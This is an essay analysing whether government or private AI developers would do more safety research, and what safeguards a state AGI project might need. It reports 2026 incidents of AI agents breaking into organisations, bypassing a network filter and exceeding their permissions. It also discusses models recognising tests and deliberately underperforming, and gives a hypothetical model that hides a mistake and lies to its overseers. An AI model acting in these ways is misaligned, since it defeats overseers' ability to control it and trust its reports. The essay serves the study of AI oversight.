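Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared government-owned and privately owned facilities under two US laws that apply to both. For the Clean Air Act, they followed 3,102 power stations and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 per cent of the power stations and 18 per cent of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 89 per cent of the utilities. They adjusted for a facility's past violations, its state and the income of the surrounding county, among other things.

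In an average year, about 11 per cent of the power stations and hospitals broke an air pollution rule and about 5 per cent committed a serious breach. Public facilities did somewhat worse on all four of the study's measures:

| Measure | Difference at public facilities | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any air pollution breach in a year | +1 percentage point | 9% higher |
| Chance of a serious air pollution breach | +1 percentage point | 20% higher |
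| Health violations per water utility per year | +0.02 | 14% higher |
| Missed water tests and reports per utility per year | +0.18 | 29% higher |

These differences are statistically significant but small. When Konisky and Teodoro looked at every large source of air pollution instead of only power stations and hospitals, the gap was no longer significant. Public power stations and hospitals that broke the rules were also about 20 per cent less likely to be fined. Regulators also seemed slightly less likely to take formal action against public water utilities, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

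Their explanation is that a public manager finds it harder to pay for compliance and has less to fear from breaking the rules. Suppose a filter costs $1.5 million and the fine for not having one is $10 million. A private manager who sees a 20 per cent chance of the fine expects to lose $2 million without the filter, so she buys it. A public manager must first persuade the city council to raise water charges, and would give up $300,000 to avoid doing so, which makes buying the filter equivalent to a $1.8 million loss for her. If her chance of a fine is only 16 per cent, she expects to lose $1.6 million without the filter, so she doesn't buy it.

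A regulator also has fewer threats to use against another part of the government, because it can put a company out of business but can hardly close the Navy. Public agencies have powerful allies as well. The Tennessee Valley Authority lost in court when its Tellico Dam violated the Endangered Species Act, and then got an exemption from Congress.

The results were more mixed under a third law, the Clean Water Act. In the University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson studied 728 private and 1,787 public facilities in six states between 1997 and 2016. Town sewage works released illegal pollution more often than private facilities did, but other public facilities, such as hospitals and power stations, did so less often. A public facility's violations fell after regulators took action against it, but Earnhart and Jacobson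 found no such effect at private ones.

Both studies examined compliance rather than research. Most of these facilities use technology that engineers have understood for decades, so their managers seldom need to discover new hazards. The results are better evidence of how well an outside regulator could control a state AI project than of what the project would choose to study.

### Reactors under new owners

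From the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. The new owners depended on market prices for their revenue, and some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept, so that improvements at reactors nationwide would not be credited to the sales. After the sales, workers' radiation exposure fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, as did the number of fires, unplanned changes in power and serious enforcement actions. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that output rose by 10 per cent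 over the same change of ownership, so the safety gains did not come from running the reactors less.

Hausman suggests that the pursuit of profit also encouraged safety. An independent owner earns nothing while a reactor is shut, whereas a utility whose regulator lets it recover its costs from customers loses less. An owner who wants to avoid long shutdowns has good reason to maintain the plant well.

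Part of this result has not held up well. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect disappeared when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman answered their criticisms in a published *Comment* (2019). On either view, there is no sign that the sales made reactors less safe, although some policymakers had predicted they would.

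*Electricity Market Deregulation* (Karney, 2019) explains, however, that the sellers were investor-owned utilities. Most of these reactors therefore passed from one private owner to another, so the sales tested a change in how the owner made money, not state against private ownership. Hausman also stresses that her explanation depends on a strict regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, and that an owner about to close a reactor for good might skip repairs. She could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly.

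Comparisons between countries do not favour one kind of owner either. In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) studied the reliability of reactors in 38 countries, which is related to safety but not the same thing. From 2009 to 2018, US reactors were available to run 92 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent in France, where a largely state-owned company operates all of them. But French reactors had been more reliable than US ones in earlier decades, and researchers at the time credited standard designs and a single national operator that could pass lessons between sites. Benson also cites a study of Indian states that moved their coal plants into separate state-owned companies. Breakdowns and other forced shutdowns fell by 25 per cent, so reorganising a state operator can improve its performance without a change of owner.

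None of this shows who does more safety research. A reactor's new owner could benefit from decades of government-funded experiments, including the LOFT tests. Competition may even improve operations while reducing research. Jamasb and Pollitt (2008), in *Liberalisation and R&D in network industries*, found that electricity companies' research spending fell after governments opened their markets to competition. Their finding covers all research, but safety research would have been easy to cut because a company that pays for it shares the benefit with its competitors.

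### The argument for public AI laboratories

AI companies have a particular financial reason to hurry. Schneier and Sanders point out that a leading model is very expensive to train and loses most of its value within months, when a newer one appears. If a company expects a model to earn money for a year, a six-month delay for safety research could cost it half of that income. A public laboratory funded by appropriations would lose nothing comparable by waiting.

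An August 2026 proposal would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors decided that the companies could not make enough money. The government would then split each company in two. Public laboratories would develop the models, while local or regional utilities would run the data centres and sell computing power, as some towns do with water. The laboratories would train a model only when the public benefit justified the cost, and would avoid repeating each other's enormous training runs.

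Public ownership would account for only part of the safety gained under this plan. Schneier and Sanders also want the laboratories to concentrate on making AI useful and to stop pursuing AGI, which would remove much of the danger whoever owned them. That benefit would be lost if a government took over the same companies to reach AGI before China. Schneier and Sanders rightly cite spaceflight and nuclear power as successes of public research, but NASA flew with damaged seals and the AEC underfunded its reactor safety experiments.

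Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government take a stake in AI companies would change less. The public would get a share of the profits, but a company would still lose money by delaying a model. The stake would do little for safety research unless the government used its votes to change what the company studied.

### The argument against

Governments want AI for purposes that can conflict with safety. Anthropic let the US government use its models for national security but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to these limits early in 2026, and the Cairo Review describes the dispute as one over who decides which uses are safe. In a state project, the developer and the military customer would both answer to the president, so the developer could not refuse as Anthropic did. The Cairo Review also mentions reports that the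 National Security Agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese computer networks. An agency that finds a model's hacking skill useful has reasons both to support and to oppose research on suppressing it.

The government has also been more cautious than a private developer. In 2026 it temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, because officials believed that someone had found a way round its safeguards. Anthropic had judged the model ready for release and said the problem was limited. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. It was much less cautious about its own uses of a model than about what strangers might do with one, so a state project would probably fund research on misuse by strangers before research on the hazards of government use.

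Other critics expect a state project to be slow and ineffective. In *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, cites the failed launch of the government's health insurance website and the billions the tax authority needed to replace old software. He expects politicians to choose data centre sites to please their districts, and a new president to change which sources a model treats as reliable.

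Bureaucracy slows safety research as well as the AI development that some people think moves too fast. If hiring an engineer takes nine months, the safety group waits as long as everyone else, and it may suffer more if it is already short of staff. Staffing could get worse under Schneier and Sanders's proposal to set salaries at civil service levels and let unhappy employees leave. The few people who understand the most capable models could then take their knowledge to any remaining private companies. The Cairo Review describes the same risk in China, where the state could easily seize a leading laboratory but might lose its best researchers by doing so.

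### One Western project or several

In an analysis for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the most ambitious version of state control, in which all Western work on AGI would move into one project. They consider how this would affect racing, the security of the models and the concentration of power.

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that ending the race between companies by merging them would help as much as it seems. Teams inside one project can still compete, and a government could slow separate companies down by regulating them. Companies may also compete to be safer, and a single project would lose the incentives that this competition creates. Companies examine each other's models for faults, publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and make safer products if customers want them and can recognise them.

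Competition encourages safety research only on problems that customers can see. A business can tell if a chatbot insults its clients, so AI companies have a commercial reason to study that. They gain little in the market from studying whether a model would behave differently if nobody were watching, because customers can't tell. This is the multitask problem again, with customers in place of the ministry. Competition is therefore likely to support research on everyday failures better than research on rare and severe ones.

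A single project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling Western computing power might lengthen the American lead and allow more time to stop and do safety research at the most dangerous stage. China could respond by merging its own laboratories, by trying harder to steal the models or by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government security, but it would also attract heavier and earlier attacks.

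Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would concentrate power. Someone could make a model secretly loyal to the people who control it, and few people outside the project would have the skill to notice. The project would also be close to a government that already has an army and a police force. Its designers could add checks, such as requiring it to share its models with private companies, but a government can repeal such a rule once it becomes inconvenient, whereas a company has to sell access to its models to survive.

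Hadshar and Davidson's best guess, which they hold loosely, is that a single project would be harmful overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. They list several ways this could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project could keep its models secure, or regulation might fail to slow the race between companies. They also put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many other researchers do. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent would accept more concentrated power in return for extra months of safety research, if a merger did provide them. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them.

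### What the companies did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

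On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described OpenAI's more impressive decision to drop the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions.

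These decisions count against the claim that a company under commercial pressure will never stop. OpenAI meets the power test, because somebody there could act on a bad finding even when a product was nearly ready. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had the model, whereas NASA and the Soviet reactor ministry had warnings and carried on.

But the training pauses came after the incidents, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI's summer pause lasted two weeks, while NASA stopped flying the Shuttle for more than two years after each of its two accidents. The accidents killed fourteen people, so NASA had far stronger reasons to stop than the AI companies did. It also had no rival that could launch a competing shuttle, whereas an AI company that stopped for two years would probably lose all its customers.

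The companies' promises have been less durable. Anthropic used to say that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for what its models could do. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the race model's prediction that a developer takes only as much care over safety as its lead allows. Six months later Anthropic paused some training anyway, so neither the promise nor its removal reliably predicted what it did.

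In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). This looks like the kind of competition to be safer that Hadshar and Davidson describe. Amodei also called for the industry and governments to agree on a slower pace, which no company can arrange alone.

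### The missing figures

Comparing the shares of staff, computing power and money that companies and governments give to safety research would be the obvious way to settle the argument. Nobody can do this properly, because none of the leading AI companies appears to publish these figures regularly or have them audited.

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI, which promised in July 2023 that over the next four years it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI much more capable than people. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team responsible never received anything close to that share. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. This is a bad result by the survival test, though some of the researchers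 moved to other safety work at the company.

Companies may still spend more on safety research than governments do. A company with a research budget of $10 billion could exceed the yearly budget of Britain's AI Security Institute by spending 1 per cent of it on safety. But without a shared definition, a company could count the filters that keep its chatbot polite as safety research, as US agencies did with nanotechnology for cleaning up pollution. Figures are also missing on both sides of the comparison, since the Genesis Mission does not report what it spends on AI safety either.

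### Better than what?

Schneier and Sanders compare a public laboratory under close democratic scrutiny with companies that answer mainly to investors. Nighohossian compares an ordinary government department with an efficient market. Each side's comparison favours the developer it prefers, because neither side considers who could stop that developer.

TVA's reactors, which need licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), show that a government can police its own operators. In 1985 TVA shut all five of its working reactors because of safety problems. It could not restart any without the NRC's consent, and the first did not run again until 1988. Congress had exempted TVA's dam from an environmental law, but it did not intervene to get the reactors restarted. The NRC could keep them shut by withholding permission, so it did not have to rely on fines, which a public body can pass on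 to the people it serves.

| Arrangement | Who can refuse the next step | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Company without a licensing regulator | mostly its own executives | US AI companies in 2026 |
| Company that needs a regulator's permission | the regulator | privately owned US reactors |
| State project that polices itself | the officials who run it | Atomic Energy Commission |
| State project that needs an outsider's permission | the outside regulator | TVA's reactors |

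A state project with an outside regulator is probably safer than a company without one, because it has less to lose by waiting and the regulator can make it wait. A regulated company is probably safer than a state project that polices itself, for the reasons that led Congress to break up the AEC. The evidence is too weak to say whether a regulated company is safer than a regulated state project. Konisky and Teodoro's results slightly favour companies, Earnhart and Jacobson found public facilities more responsive to enforcement, and Hausman's study of reactors suggests that how owners earn their money can affect safety even when all of them are private.

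Washington is most likely to face a choice between a company with little regulation and a state project that regulates itself. No US law requires a licence for an advanced AI model, and the Department of Energy, the most likely home for a state project, already judges the safety of its own reactors and weapons plants. The arguments for the two sides are most evenly matched in this case. The company has rivals who may expose its mistakes, but it also has a commercial reason to hurry. The state project can wait, but its sponsor may not let it, and secrecy may keep outsiders from finding out.

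Governments can also pay for safety research without building the technology, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute, but the researchers may not see a model until it is nearly finished. Researchers inside a state project could study a model from the first day of training, if the person in charge of the schedule let them.

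## Proposed safeguards for a government AGI project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project-style programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. That wording includes a goal and a pace but no safety condition. Several authors have proposed safeguards for such a project or other ways to organise one. Nobody has tried any of these designs, so the case for each depends on reasoning and comparisons with older programmes.

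Max Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to AGI. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he rejected the idea of a government AGI project, calling it a "suicide race". He argued that a system better than people at general thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself at a terrifying rate. Nobody knows how to control such a system, he said, and developers in a race would have no chance to find out. He wanted the United States to build AI tools for science, medicine, industry and defence instead.

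Tegmark wrote that leading experts agree there is no reliable way to align such a system. Hastings-Woodhouse finds little consensus on how hard the problem is, and cites Anthropic's view that it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. Both can be right, because experts may agree that no method exists today but disagree about how long it will take to find one. Tegmark's conclusion depends on the stronger claim that no method will be found in time.

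Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, would keep the large programme but model it on Apollo. Chessen is a former diplomat, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. By their estimate, the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each took about 0.4 per cent of US economic output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. They prefer Apollo as a model because it was public and civilian. They fear that a secret military project would make the public distrust AI, as the association with weapons made people distrust nuclear power.

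Heavy investment in safety and security research is the fourth of the proposal's seven aims, though the proposal gives no figure. One of its reasons is that serious accidents would discourage people from using AI. This supports studying failures the public would notice more strongly than it supports studying hidden ones. Apollo is also a mixed precedent, because it too was a race with a deadline, and its openness did not prevent the Apollo 1 fire.

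### A crash programme for safety

Samuel Hammond had proposed a different kind of crash programme 18 months before the Commission's report. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), he suggested forcing the leading AI companies into a joint venture under government officials, who would sort their work into three tiers of risk. Companies could freely continue low-risk work, which then included nearly all commercial products. To build models somewhat more powerful than the best available, they would have to disclose their plans in confidence and accept outside audits. They could carry out the largest training runs only in government data centres disconnected from outside networks, and would have to work together on alignment research.

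Hammond argues that the market leaves some useful experiments undone. A company has little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that performs worse but is easier to understand. It also has good reason not to deliberately train a model to misbehave, although researchers could learn a lot from watching one. He thought the government could fund such work with several billion dollars, compared with the Manhattan Project's $24 billion in today's money.

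This is the only proposal whose main product would be knowledge of hazards. But Hammond also wants the project to build models far beyond what companies can afford, so that researchers see dangerous behaviour years early. He accepts that one of these models might turn out to be a superintelligence, and would rather find out under controlled conditions. That argument works only if the isolation holds and the participating companies do not use what they learn to build more capable models outside the project.

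### Reports and dissent

Hastings-Woodhouse starts from the assumption that the US government has already taken over AGI development. She interviewed experts on AI safety and governance, then described seven features that could make the project less dangerous.

Technical teams would have to report test results at regular intervals, such as every quarter, after any large increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list of dangerous ones. Effective compute is a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in algorithms. Company policies at the time set the threshold for a large increase at twofold for OpenAI, fourfold for Anthropic and sixfold for Google DeepMind.

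The reports would go to the project's board, named officials in the executive branch, the internal auditors and a team that estimates risk. A programme manager could not quietly hold one back. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the system US agencies use for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

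The list is the weak point because reports can cover only what the tests measure. Companies have often left their danger thresholds vague, and a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly on it. While researchers develop better tests, Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore set the reporting thresholds well below the level at which work must stop.

Employees and contractors who disagree with a decision would have a separate channel. Hastings-Woodhouse wants this channel to be one that must resolve complaints, not merely inform leaders of them. Her model is a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which three people, ideally from outside the complainant's chain of command, review the case, and the complainant can appeal. In the AGI project, a surrogate could argue the case so that the complainant stays anonymous.

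Fear of retaliation has deterred people from using such channels elsewhere. A surrogate might not help much in a small team, where the technical details could reveal who had complained. The law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but a researcher with an ambiguous test result may be unable to prove that the danger is either. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests also protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

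### Stopping a training run

Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run by calling a designated senior colleague, who would carry out the order without asking anyone else. Senior staff would take turns in this post and have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The caller might have an hour to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams. If the teams found the concern credible, it would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. The board would decide whether to resume the run. The president could also order a halt through the same designated person.

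Toyota gives its production workers a similar power, with a cable that anyone can pull to stop the line. A mistaken stop at a car factory loses a few minutes, whereas a false alarm at an AGI project could idle an enormous data centre, and a spy could halt work on purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses a weaker version in which staff can only request a halt. She thinks letting staff halt work themselves is safer, because nobody can rule out a danger that develops within hours, and requiring senior approval for longer halts limits the damage a saboteur could do.

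Planned checkpoints would matter more than emergencies. The project would stop before and after the main training run, before staff used the model internally, and each time before giving it access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. Work would resume only if the team could make this case. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, as the Drell panel wanted for nuclear weapons.

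Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. She concludes that a project which followed her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. The possible pause is the hardest part of her design to reconcile with the Commission's goal. A president who launched the project to beat China to AGI would have to accept that, under its own rules, the project might have to stop before it built AGI.

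### A board with legal power

A civilian board of technical experts would make the decisions at these checkpoints. Congress would give the board legal authority to approve or forbid training at each new level of computing power, and to decide which research tasks a model may do inside the project. Board members would have the same access as on-site contractors to data centres, information and staff. A simple majority could decide minor, reversible matters, such as a change in testing methods, but resuming a halted training run would require a supermajority.

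Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board whose members would be chosen by the president and Senate, like those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Unlike that board's recommendations, its decisions would be binding. It would resemble an independent technical authority, but she does not give it its own funding.

Vacancies have severely weakened the nuclear board, so the voting rule for an AGI board deserves more attention than she gives it. A five-seat board that requires a two-thirds majority needs four votes when full. If the president leaves two seats empty and the rule counts only sitting members, two votes are enough to approve a training run. If the rule counts every seat, the three remaining members cannot approve anything, and a president who wants the project to continue has to fill the vacancies. He could choose allies, but they would at least need Senate confirmation.

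Finding qualified members could also be difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk. She suggests recruiting from CAISI, independent safety research groups and defence testing organisations. In a secret project, the members would also be among the few outside reviewers with security clearance, so almost nobody else could notice a weak board's mistakes.

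The board would judge only technical safety, while elected leaders and other officials would decide how to use the model. This would limit the power of an unelected body, but it would also prevent the board from objecting if the government used a perfectly controllable model to spy on its citizens. Hastings-Woodhouse treats concentration of power as outside the scope of her work.

### Auditors, forecasters and automated researchers

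Two further groups, internal auditors and a risk team, would inform the board but have no vote. The auditors would check whether staff followed the safety rules and would try to show how the project's alignment methods could fail. Ordinary government auditors probably lack the expertise, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like the one Congress created for reconstruction in Afghanistan. The risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint and forecast it several steps ahead.

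Hastings-Woodhouse separates the risk team from the people who decide what to do about the risk, because someone who wants to proceed may bias the estimate. In 1983 the National Research Council recommended keeping the two tasks distinct in federal agencies but did not recommend separating the staff, fearing they would stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes of AGI justify separate teams, with weekly meetings to keep them in touch. Neither arrangement provides a reliable way to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, on which experts differ enormously. A precise number could mislead the board, as happened with readers of the 1975 reactor safety study.

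For similar reasons, she would keep the analysts who track China's progress apart from the people who build the model. Builders who exaggerate a rival's progress can expect more money and less scrutiny. Another team, in a national laboratory outside the secret core of the project, would develop ways to verify a treaty that limits AI. If the project had to stop, the government could then offer China a mutual halt that both sides could verify.

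The last feature Hastings-Woodhouse proposes concerns AI systems that do AI research themselves. The safety teams would write a plan for using them, and the board would have to approve it. The plan would limit the authority that people hand over to these systems and list the safety experiments they should run. It would also cap how much they may speed up the project, because people have to check their work. She estimates that if AI made research 30 times faster, review could take at least 30 times as many hours, so a project with 20 reviewers would need 600. A manager under pressure could be tempted to let AI systems review each other instead, which the cap addresses. The manager could still use most of the systems to make the model more capable, because she does not reserve any of their time for safety.

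### Three other designs

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls work in progress, proposes a coalition of democracies modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would pay one or more companies to develop AGI, and ban other large training runs on their territory unless the project approved them.

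The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release it to others, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Members would also need a two-thirds vote to adopt the policy on when development may continue. But starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently approve one by itself if it fell within that policy. This is a gap if danger can begin during training.

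As a cruder check for the other founders, half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. The switches are mainly meant to stop the United States from seizing the project. Forethought expects the project's near-monopoly to create time for a pause, and thinks even a few months could be hugely valuable, but proposes no budget for the research needed during the pause.

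Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the main AI companies. It resembles the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost but the United States leads. The allies would probably have no vote, but Washington would consult them, and they could leave if they disliked its decisions. The threat of leaving carries some weight because Dutch and Taiwanese companies make machines and chips that the project would need.

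The partners would begin with a pilot model, test it throughout its development, and pay for a larger one only if the pilot went well. Belfield ranks this design as safer than a purely national or private project but less feasible than either. He expects the allies' combined resources to produce a clear lead, which would let the project spend the proper time and money on safety. In the race model, a lead allows more caution but does not guarantee it, and Belfield proposes no minimum for safety research. He also notes that the F-35 programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns, which lead managers to look for work to cut.

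*America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI (2025), is the most explicit about resources. It draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists to describe a heavily guarded national project, and proposes setting aside "a significant compute and talent budget" for methods of controlling superintelligence. Private investors would help pay for more capable models in return for a share of the profits. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, ideally with money that does not expire at the end of the year, because investors have little reason to fund them.

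This division would make it harder for a manager to move safety money into training, since the money would come from different sources. The amount would still depend on Congress. Harris and Harris do not say what share they consider significant. They also want the leaders responsible for strategy, security and control to approve major training runs jointly, but do not say whether one leader could block the others. A full-time official for AI control would have some authority over development but would report to the project's leadership.

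Their project would face intense pressure to hurry. It would try to delay China's progress, including by sabotage, while building superintelligence itself. Many of the company insiders they interviewed already doubted that their own leaders, under extreme pressure to release new capabilities, would act on signs that a model was being deceptive. They were told that the temptation is to apply a superficial fix.

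None of the proposals gives a percentage for safety research:

| Proposal | Who approves risky development | Resources for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond | government officials, under agreed risk tiers | several billion dollars for the whole project |
| Chessen and Martell | not specified | heavy investment, no figure |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | expert board | a team for each line of research, no budget |
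| Forethought | member countries, mostly by simple majority | none specified |
| Belfield | US government, after consulting allies | whatever a lead makes possible |
| Harris and Harris | several project leaders jointly | a significant set-aside, no figure |

### A deceptive model near a deadline

A hypothetical example shows the difference these arrangements could make. A government project has 100 units of computing power for the year. It has allotted 85 to training its main model, 10 to safety research and 5 to routine testing. The president expects a demonstration in 60 days. Training has used 75 units and was expected to need 10 more, but because of problems it now needs 14 over the next 50 days. The safety researchers have 5 units left.

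Then testers find that in 12 of 200 tasks the model deleted the record of a mistake and told its overseers that nothing had gone wrong. To find out why, they would have to train smaller copies of the model in different ways and see which learn to deceive. That would take 45 days and 4 units. Alternatively, engineers could spend 4 days and 1 unit training the model to be honest in tasks like the ones it failed.

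Suppose first that the programme manager controls the safety budget. He chooses the quick fix, and the model deceives nobody in the next 200 tests. He gives the other 4 safety units to the main training run, which finishes on time. He can defend each step, because the testers never proved the model was dangerous and the problem seems to have gone away.

But 200 tests without deception show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the model deceives its overseers in less than about 1.5 per cent of tasks. If it does 10,000 tasks a day, that could mean up to about 150 deceptions a day. Even this limit assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests. The fix may have taught it to recognise the tests, and the researchers who could have checked this have no computing power left.

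Now suppose the safety units belong to a board whose approval the project needs to continue. The board and the manager receive the testers' report at the same time, and the training run stops. The board uses 4 units for the longer study. If the researchers trace the deception to a flaw in training, correct it and find no deception in new kinds of test, the board can let the run resume. The demonstration will be at least five weeks late, and the manager will have to ask for 4 more units or accept a weaker model. If the researchers find no explanation, the manager has no safety case and the run stays stopped.

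The board could be wrong. The model may have deleted the records because of a badly written instruction, and the country would then have lost weeks to a false alarm while a rival kept working. If only one such alarm in five is real, the board will impose four needless delays for every danger it catches. Whether those delays are justified depends on how bad the danger is and how close the rival is, and the project's leaders may know little about either.

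The board needs both the veto and the computing power. If it had only a veto, which is roughly what Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, it could stop the run but would have to ask the manager for the 4 units, and its refusal would become harder to defend with each week that passed without an answer. Computing power alone would let the researchers find the cause of the deception, but the manager could still go ahead with the run.
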